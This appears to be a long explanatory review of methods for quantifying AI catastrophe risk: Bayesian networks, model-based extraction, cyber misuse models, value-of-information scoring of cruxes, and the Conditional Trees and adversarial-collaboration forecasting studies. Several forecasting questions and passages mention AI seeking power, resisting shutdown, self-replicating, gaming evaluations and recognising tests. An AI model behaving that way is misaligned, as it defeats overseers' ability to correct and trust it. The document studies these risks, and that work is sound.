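Hana and Ivo differ by 20 points when each uses their own structure. Switching structures changes Hana's total by 7 points and Ivo's by 6, so structure explains about 6.5 points of the gap. The other 13.5 come from the probabilities they assign, so agreeing on a diagram would leave most of their disagreement in place.

Some people will refuse to put numbers into a structure they think is wrong. A few entries in the 2023 model are blank because reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's premises. Such refusals leave only the answers on the shared nodes to compare.

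Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models and don't see this as a problem. When models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can be more confident in those answers. Comparing models that give different answers helps identify which assumptions matter most. Two models can also give different estimates of a risk and still rank policies in the same order. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with better track records, but models of AI catastrophe have no track record, so their weights would have to come from judgment.

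### Extracting networks from texts

Building a network by hand is slow, and many of the people whose views matter are too busy to do it. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) tries using language models to extract networks from what people have already written. The language model first lists the claims in a text and the arrows between them, then fills in the probabilities. It uses the author's numbers if there are any and otherwise interprets words such as "likely". For anything still missing, it assumes as much uncertainty as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no claim.

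Carlsmith's report has been mapped as a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows. If every node is a yes-or-no claim, the network needs at least 59 probabilities. Carlsmith gave only six for the main premises, so many of the others must come from interpretation or guesswork.

Nobody has properly measured the system's accuracy, and *AMTAIR*, the chapter that describes it, says a full validation "remains future work". The chapter mentions 70–80% accuracy on structure only as a level that might make the system useful.

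In a small test, two people with experience in formal logic each extracted a network by hand from another paper about AI and existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the main claims and how they were connected, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. One reason is that a phrase such as "may intensify" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%. Each person needed four to six hours, while the system processed the same paper in under two minutes.

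Even the simplest demonstration, which concerns rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, swaps two probabilities, a mistake that a coherence check would catch. The output gives a 32% chance of wet grass and a 45% chance that the sprinkler is on, but its own tables imply about 45% for the grass and 32% for the sprinkler (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4).

The system is therefore better suited to drafting a structure than to supplying the numbers. Someone could run it on an essay from each side of a dispute, then ask the writers to correct the diagrams and fill in the probability tables.

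### A network with benchmark scores as inputs

The most developed example of expert elicitation for an AI risk network is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It presents nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by major governments. Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

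For example, 100 groups making 10 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $500,000 in damage per success, would cause $10 million in damage. If AI raised the attempts to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the damage would be $22.5 million. (These figures are invented.)

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' tactics. They used crime data and case studies to estimate each factor for attackers without AI, and an expert reviewed each model. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

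This lets anyone check the capability node. When a new AI comes out, its benchmark scores determine which estimates to use, so nobody has to ask the experts again. Two people who disagree about how much damage it will do can at least start from the same scores.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine models, discussed them and then gave a second round. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the benchmark problem was harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable AIs. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often smaller increases in the quantities, and their estimates were less uncertain than the humans' estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is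 partly circular, especially if the AI can tell that it is part of an evaluation.

Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the best AI available at the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a 2026 post about the project, acknowledges that the project's models treat all inputs as independent. This can cause the same kind of error as the shortcut in the three-node example. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all AIs can do both while the other half can do neither. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so treating them as independent gives the attack a 25% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. The team had considered modeling the dependence, but that would mean asking experts for even more numbers, which they might estimate poorly.

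A commenter on the post questioned the whole approach and suggested simply asking experts how much damage to expect. The models leave out important effects, such as more attackers adopting a profitable method or victims improving their defenses. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that an explicit structure shows where they disagree. With a broad question, each expert might imagine a different scenario.

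The commenter's best point was that if experts agree on all the narrow questions but still disagree about the overall estimate, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. A model that uses only the narrow answers hides this disagreement because someone else chose how to combine them. The team didn't claim to have settled the matter, but hopes to collect both broad and narrow estimates and use the broad ones to calibrate the narrow ones.

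### Why loss of control lacks similar indicators

The cyber models cover people misusing AI that does what its users want, so they don't measure the control belief. Jackson and colleagues help explain why extending the method to loss of control would be difficult.

Cyber modelers can start from MITRE ATT&CK, an agreed list of steps, but loss of control has no equivalent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces step-by-step routes to harm for both sudden and gradual loss of control. Until the field agrees on the steps, however, modelers will find it hard to decide which benchmarks belong to which nodes.

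Loss of control also has no close historical parallels. Murray and colleagues could look up how often companies suffer ransomware attacks and how much they cost, but for loss of control there is no such baseline to adjust and no record to test the finished model against.

Even a good benchmark would probably show only whether an AI has a skill, not how likely the AI is to use it. This matters less for cybercrime, because human criminals supply the motive. In a loss of control, the AI might need a motive of its own, and a benchmark for motives has the problem Cotra raised, that training may only have taught the AI to game the test.

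*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that research on existing systems can establish particular ways for AI to fail, but can't by itself establish a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. It also warns against combining misalignment, human misuse, organizational failure and competitive pressure into "one universal risk equation". A Bayesian network can represent each of these with its own nodes, but someone still has to estimate the conditional probabilities.

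The cyber team has chosen a more qualitative approach for loss of control. For now, anyone who builds a network of the whole dispute can connect its capability nodes to test results but must rely mostly on judgment for its control nodes. New benchmark scores could then bring two people's beliefs about capability together without changing their disagreement about control.

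## Choosing questions whose answers would change minds

Two people who have drawn their dispute as a network still have to decide which nodes to watch. They want cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Many popular talking points are poor cruxes. In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The answer would not have changed the median member's estimate of AI risk in either group. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and danger, and others pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

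Wording can also spoil a question. Both groups thought it mattered whether AIs tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their goals. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this behavior was useless to the median member of each group. One participant said the behavior was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

### How much one person expects to learn

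The answer to a good crux is uncertain, and learning it would change the person's forecast. Value of information (VOI) combines these two properties into one number, the amount the person expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure learning with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance scores log 0.2, or −0.70, if it happens and log 0.8, or −0.10, if it doesn't. (These logs are base 10, and scores closer to zero are better.) If the right probability is p and someone says q instead, the score they can expect to lose is

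D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event, the formula for VOI is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

In the study's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and she would raise her risk estimate to 28% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't follows from the other three numbers: (20% − 35% × 28%) / 65%, or 15.7%. The calculation is then:

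- If it happens: D(28%, 20%) = 0.00797
- If it doesn't: D(15.7%, 20%) = 0.00266
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

A VOI of 0.0045 is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the highest VOI that any question could have for Alice. A question that told her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have this maximum VOI, which is 0.2 × log(1 / 0.2) + 0.8 × log(1 / 0.8) = 0.217. Alice's crux has about 2.1% of the maximum, which is similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions.

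The study uses logs because many of its forecasters gave very low probabilities, and a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The log score alone ranks the second move higher, since the formula for D gives 0.00017 for the first and 0.0015 for the second. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, giving 4.9% for the first and 0.8% for the second.

"Percent of maximum" can also mislead, because the maximum is about 70 times larger for someone whose forecast is 25% than for someone whose forecast is 0.1%. Both could have a crux worth 5% of their maximum, even though the person at 25% expects to learn far more from it.

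### How much closer two people expect to get

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). This adds up what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. The formula is

VOD = disagreement now − (P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C)

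The two people usually give the crux different probabilities, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A crux with a positive VOD is convergent and should bring them closer together, while one with a negative VOD is divergent and should push them further apart. Dividing VOD by the current disagreement gives the percent of maximum.

The study's worked example pairs Blake, a skeptic, with Yael, a member of the concerned group. The crux is whether METR or a similar evaluator will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

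| | Chance of this finding | Risk now | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Their odds on the finding are 0.176 and 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%. Their disagreement is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 after a finding and 0.401 without one. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get an expected gap of 21.48 points. (Averaging the two gaps in points directly gives about 21.7.)

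All of this convergence comes from the case where evaluators find nothing. If seven years passed without a finding, the gap would narrow by 3.5 points, almost entirely because Yael would become less worried. A finding would widen the gap by 7.6 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. Weighted by probability, the narrowing is 2.7 points and the widening is 1.7 points.

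Yael shouldn't expect even that. The expected gap is still 22.7 points if we replace the compromise probability with her own 31.5%, though it falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Each person's current forecast is the average of the forecasts they expect to end up with, so the expected gap can shrink only if the two people disagree about how likely the crux is. If they agree on that probability, VOD is zero or negative.

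The ideal convergent crux is therefore an event that two people consider unequally likely but would interpret the same way. In another of the study's examples, one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%. The first gives AI-driven "transformative" economic growth by 2030 a 1% chance, and the second gives it 44%. Both would put the risk of extinction at 90% if that growth happened and below 1% if it didn't. This crux scores 99.3% of the maximum because the whole dispute is about whether the growth will happen.

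A capability question can settle a disagreement about capability, but not one about control. The two groups in the 2023 study already agreed that powerful AI will probably exist by 2100. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, their median estimates imply that learning whether it will exist by then would increase their expected disagreement by about 2%, because a yes would worry the concerned group more and barely affect the skeptics.

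Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much one group expects the other to learn, by combining one group's updates with the other group's probability for the crux. For the question about evaluators, the skeptics' median VOI is about 120 times higher with the concerned group's probabilities than with their own. Such a large difference suggests a bet, because the concerned group expects the skeptics to be more surprised than the skeptics themselves expect.

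### Red flags and green flags

VOI gives little weight to events that someone considers very unlikely, even dramatic ones. The study lists these separately as red flags if they would greatly raise a person's risk estimate. One was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, with the second much larger than the first. The median skeptic gave this only a 0.2% chance, but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened.

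With those numbers, the question scores about 0.5% of the maximum VOI. A question about an event that had a 20% chance of happening but would only double the estimate, to 0.2%, would score 1.3%. The second question is therefore the better choice for research, though the first still matters when planning how to respond to a crisis. Naming a red flag in advance also makes it harder to explain the event away afterward.

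Green flags are events that would greatly lower a person's estimate, and the two groups had different kinds. The skeptics' estimate would have halved to 0.05% if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, which is mostly about capability. The concerned group's estimate would have fallen from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle. Such an agreement is about control, and it wouldn't have changed the median skeptic's estimate.

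### The Conditional Trees study

The participants in the 2023 study proposed cruxes while arguing with each other. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way to find them, by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The team wanted people with every combination of short or long AI timelines and high or low risk estimates, which is close to the four combinations of capability and control beliefs. But 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

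A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event changes the probability of the ones after it. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. In an interview of about an hour, each person first estimated that risk. They then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would make them much more worried. They picked the best one, described it in more detail and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, with each step building on the one before. McCaslin and colleagues offered $1,000 for questions that proved to be among the most valuable.

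The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight skeptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the concerned experts' views well picked the questions they thought those experts would find most useful. This cut the list to 11, and the team added two popular questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13. Eleven concerned experts answered random subsets of three or six, so only four to six of them answered each question. The superforecasters later rated two more questions drawn from the interviews and eight more from forecasting platforms.

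On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%. The table lists the top five questions for each group, with average VOI as a percentage of the maximum. The last column, which is not from the study, classifies the questions by the two beliefs.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Belief it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat (by 2050) | 6.3% | Not asked | Control |
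| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% | Mostly control |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (until 2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% | Capability |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% | Mostly control |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make (by 2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% | Neither |
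| No AI exists that is both generally capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% | Both |
| AI spending is high, experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay too little attention (by 2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% | Both |
| Machines match human intelligence (by 2040) | 0.1% | 4.2% | Capability |

The top two questions in both columns test control, at least in part. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued signs that alignment was failing. The question about pathogens tests neither belief because it concerns how hard it is to kill everyone.

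Some of the best-scoring questions would still be hard to interpret. The answer to the question about a capable and aligned AI would be "no" if capable AI exists but isn't aligned, and also if nobody has built capable AI. On average, a "no" would multiply the experts' risk estimates by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken it as a sign that there would be no capable AI. To separate the two beliefs, it would be better to ask whether capable AI exists by 2070 and then, if it does, whether it is aligned. The question about people losing access to money and voting is hard to interpret for a different reason. As summarized, it could come true because a government ordered an obedient AI to cut off that access.

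### How the trees compared with popular questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. In the superforecasters' ratings, nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times more informative on average. The highest-scoring popular question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Questions about AI-made movies and chess-playing language models scored zero.

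The popular questions also leaned further toward capability than the interview questions did. About 48% of the topic labels the team gave to questions on the platforms covered AI progress or investment, and 19% covered alignment or harm. For the interview questions, the shares were 36% and 40%.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because platform users choose questions for many reasons, including fun, and most of the interview questions had already passed a filter that used quick ratings from the same superforecasters. It also left out the ratings of the experts, who ranked one of the popular questions, about machines matching human intelligence, third of the 13 they saw. So a question that a skeptic would learn almost nothing from can still be useful to someone else.

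The rankings are fragile, and no difference in average score between any two of the questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster gave the question about people losing access to money and voting only a 0.5% chance of coming true, but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person, and leaving them out would lower its average from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

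The filter may also have thrown away good questions. To check for this, the team randomly kept one 2030 question that both sets of raters had placed in the bottom half. It was about AI buying goods and services on its own, and the experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions.

Larger samples would help. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the ultimate question, four of the strongest indicators, and the risk of extinction with and without each indicator.

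### Why the scores can mislead

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an answer that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. On average, they can't expect the answer to any question to shift their estimate by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A low value of information (VOI) for such a person may therefore reflect their confidence rather than a bad question.

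One skeptic in the 2023 study discovered this rule partway through. Their estimate was 0.000001%, and they thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. They then realized that their estimate must already be too low and were inclined to multiply it by ten.

People can also interpret "conditional on" in two ways. Suppose the question is how risky AI would be if the US passed strict AI laws by 2030. Someone who reads the question causally imagines today's world with the laws added, and probably lowers their estimate. Someone who treats the laws as evidence may raise it, because Congress might pass them only after AI had done something alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants read it the second way, so a higher estimate doesn't mean someone considers the laws harmful. The evidential reading is right for predicting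 how forecasts will change, but choosing a policy requires the causal one.

Warning shots, meaning early disasters that reveal a danger, raise the same issue. On average, the experts in the Conditional Trees study would become more worried if AI systems cut people off from money and voting. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the study asked why, since a warning shot might frighten leaders into acting. The Institute replied that few experts had answered the question, and that the experts might expect such an event to provoke too weak a response. It added that the concerned group in the 2023 study expected deadlier warning shots to lower the risk.

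The concerned group's median estimate was 25% without any condition. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question of two escalating disasters, their median estimate if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a nearly identical question, it was 17%. The same event therefore raised their estimate in one version and lowered it in the other. Before relying on a crux, it makes sense to ask about it twice and have the person explain which way the answer would move their estimate.

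Scoring cruxes one at a time also hides how they combine. Two events may overlap so much that the second adds little after the first, or they may be alarming only together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of outcomes on four top questions. The seven who replied put the risk at 0.94% on average. Their estimate would rise about elevenfold if all four events happened and fall to about a third if none did. But even with only four questions, each person had to give 16 probabilities and 16 conditional forecasts.

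The average was higher than the earlier 0.25% mainly because two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the first survey. That is a larger change than most of the cruxes would have caused on their own.

### Different models need different questions

The two groups' rankings suggest that no single list of cruxes will suit everyone. Molly (2025) argues in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* that people often disagree because they think with different "primitives", or basic concepts. Someone with a general idea of how competent institutions are may find it almost redundant to ask how governments would handle two different crises, while someone who judges each crisis separately may need both answers.

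Giving both people the same questions can hide this difference, so Molly suggests that they forecast on each other's trees, much as Hana and Ivo filled in each other's networks. For example, a skeptic whose argument relies on how hard it would be to kill everyone might add a question about pathogens the other person had never considered. Someone worried about alignment might add one on whether developers can detect deception.

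Molly also treats inconsistent answers as useful. Someone might first estimate a risk at 10%, then think through a crux and give answers that imply 13%. McCaslin and colleagues asked people to correct such mismatches, but Molly takes them as a sign that the crux made the person think of something new.

Writing separate questions for every pair of people would take a lot of work. The Conditional Trees study needed more than 20 interviews to produce its 75 questions, and its team suggested using language models to reduce this work. Molly and a colleague tried something similar at a 2023 forecasting event, where participants judged cruxes written by other attendees and by a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 without knowing which were which. The model's cruxes scored higher on average, but the test was very small, and one of its questions was about same-sex marriage in 2050 rather than AI.

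## An adversarial collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters

Many of the cruxes described so far came from one study, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent two months trying to work out why. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It also tested whether people who disagree this much can persuade each other by talking.

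### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual academic dispute, in which each side runs its own experiments and publishes replies to the other. LessWrong's entry on the method describes a test of it with another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig. They disagreed about why people commit the conjunction fallacy, for example by judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype, while Hertwig thought some of them were reading "and" differently from how the experimenters meant it. Part of the dispute was therefore about whether people had answered the question the experimenters thought they were asking, a problem that also affects surveys about AI.

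The details vary, but the usual steps are these:

1. Each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly.
2. Both sides agree on definitions and methods, and write down what they predict and which results would change their minds.
3. A neutral arbiter settles disputes about the design and keeps the project moving.
4. The two sides publish the results together, whoever they favor, and list any disagreements that remain.

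In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) collected advice from scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Many stressed choosing an opponent with some intellectual humility. One arbiter ran the analysis without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favoring either side.

No experiment can test whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so the 2023 study relied on cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030.

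### Two months of argument

The study grew out of a forecasting tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected this was because many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them. Other critics complained that few of the experts really knew machine learning.

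The Forecasting Research Institute designed its follow-up, which ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, partly to test these explanations. It recruited the 11 skeptics from the tournament, choosing people with low risk estimates whose written reasoning stood out. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find the 11 concerned participants, the organizers first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, for recommendations. They then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records.

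The organizers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Some of the difference came from extra preparation, since the organizers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

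Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the online forum when an exchange became combative.

This process and the organizers' own work produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into quick questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions about AI regulation, two escalating disasters caused by AI, whether evaluators would find that AI can survive on its own, and explosive economic growth. The growth question covered the period up to 2070, and the other three up to 2030.

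*Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025. Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton page lists its title as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*. The original's subtitle referred to the method's "potential and pitfalls".

### How far the forecasts moved

Participants gave their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at the beginning and end of the project:

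| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, beginning | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, beginning | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the concerned group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typo. In the concerned group, six lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

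The arguments during the project don't explain much of this. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown seemed more achievable after public opinion changed. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about what regulation might do, and the skeptics may have influenced that change. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without the debates, so we can't measure how much the debates contributed.

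None of the concerned forecasters attributed a lower forecast to doubts about whether capable AI would arrive. The policy updates were all about society's response, which is part of the control belief. Of the other three who lowered their forecasts, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability to takeovers without extinction, and one gave no explanation.

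The conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about particular policies, concerned participants often expected to change their estimates very little, but within weeks several changed them substantially because of news about policy. People may be poor judges of what would change their minds, in which case a ranking of cruxes is only a rough guide.

### Could each side state the other's case?

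At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Both groups said the skeptics' case rested on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of empirical evidence, and people's ability to control dangerous technology. They said the concerned side's case rested on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, developers' incentives to be careless, and the tendency of many different goals to lead an AI to seek power.

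The arguments each group left out when summarizing the other side are more revealing. The skeptics had argued that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous and that there is little reason to think AI would want to harm people. Rosenberg and colleagues found neither point among the main themes of the concerned group's summaries, although a few concerned participants mentioned delays in deploying AI. The skeptics' summaries lacked the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics also added a theme of their own, that an extremely dangerous possibility deserves caution even if it is unlikely.

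Being able to repeat an argument is also weak evidence of understanding it. The organizers didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, but some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

Rosenberg and colleagues call these results "moderate evidence" in one part of their report and "strong evidence" in another that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The results do count heavily against the theory that the skeptics had never heard the case for concern, since the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

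### What each group expected by 2030

If the groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would advance, their short-run forecasts should have been far apart. These are the medians for some of the quick questions, apart from the one about evaluators, which got an hour:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the study's coding question | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 20% | 10% |
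| A robotic AI system assembles a complicated model car | 5% | 20% |
| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% |

The skeptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI's progress in coding and math. They were less optimistic about robotics and about AI that improves AI, which fits their view that some important abilities will lag behind. The widest gap in percentage points was over testing requirements, where the concerned group expected the government to act.

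This seems odd because the skeptics' case relied partly on society responding well. They may have expected a response once AI began to cause harm, but not expected much harm by 2030. The concerned group could expect rules and still doubt they would be good enough. The order reversed on the longer question about regulation, where the skeptics' median was 50% and the concerned group's was 36%, so the forecasts depend heavily on the exact policy.

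None of this would settle much by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single short-run question could explain only about 5–10% of the disagreement. They didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once.

### What each group most wanted to know

The table lists the questions with the highest value of information for each group. The scores are medians, as a percentage of the maximum.

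| Event by 2030 | Top question for | Skeptics' score | Concerned group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | Skeptics | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | Skeptics | 0.45% | 0% |
| AI autonomously and intentionally sways a democratic election | Skeptics | 0.03% | 0.09% |
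| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | Skeptics | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| The US and China belong to an AI safety body that takes existential risk seriously | Skeptics | 0.03% | 0.71% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 0% | 2.04% |
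| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution that should work | Concerned | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 0.90% | 1.35% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment. The skeptics wanted to know whether technology could kill everyone and whether AI would seek power outside thought experiments. Only the question about evaluators is mainly about what AI can do. Popular questions about capability were of little use. For example, the median member of either group would not have changed their forecast if AI had written several top-ten phone apps and published academic reviews by itself.

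Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two lists are alike only in that each begins with a question about whether like-minded people will change their minds. That conclusion depends on how they ranked the questions. They used the raw value of information, which puts the question about evaluators eighth for the skeptics, but ranking by percentage of the maximum, as in the table, would put it second. Neither rank is reliable, because a nearly identical question scored only 0.05% when the skeptics spent ten minutes on it instead of an hour.

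The question about an alignment solution shows the contrast best. Both groups gave a solution a 5% chance, but it would cut the concerned group's median to 2% and leave the skeptics' unchanged. A skeptic's forecast might stay the same because they already expect AI to be safe enough, which is a view about control, or because they think even unsafe AI couldn't kill everyone, which is a view about what happens after control fails. They might also distrust the judges because the concerned group would choose them, which is a reason unrelated to either view. The forecast alone can't show which reason applies.

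### When good news about control is bad news about capability

The question with the highest value of information for the concerned group was the one about explosive growth (more than 15% in a year) before 2070. It scored 8.93% of the maximum for them and 0.02% for the skeptics. But participants couldn't agree on what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. The split ran through both groups:

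| Effect of explosive growth on risk | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 5 | 5 |
| Lowers it | 2 | 6 |
| No effect | 4 | 0 |

Explosive growth would show that very capable AI exists, which is a reason to worry, but also that people had managed to use it for a while without losing control of it. Stella, a concerned participant, described it as a scenario in which humanity had found a way to control such systems. Hank, a skeptic, thought it could make a world that relied on AI more vulnerable to disruption.

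Suppose two people both see a 50% chance that capable AI will exist and a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 20% (the numbers are invented). Then they learn that AI has produced explosive growth, so both are certain that capable AI exists. The first is greatly reassured about control and lowers the conditional risk to 15%, while the second is only slightly reassured and lowers it to 30%. Because capable AI is now certain, these are also their total risks. The first person's total has fallen and the second's has risen, although both have become more confident in capability and in control.

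The concerned group split on the question about evaluators for the same reason. Xander would have added ten percentage points to account for shorter timelines. Zoe would have been a bit less worried, because the finding would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem. Riley could see both effects and didn't know which would be larger.

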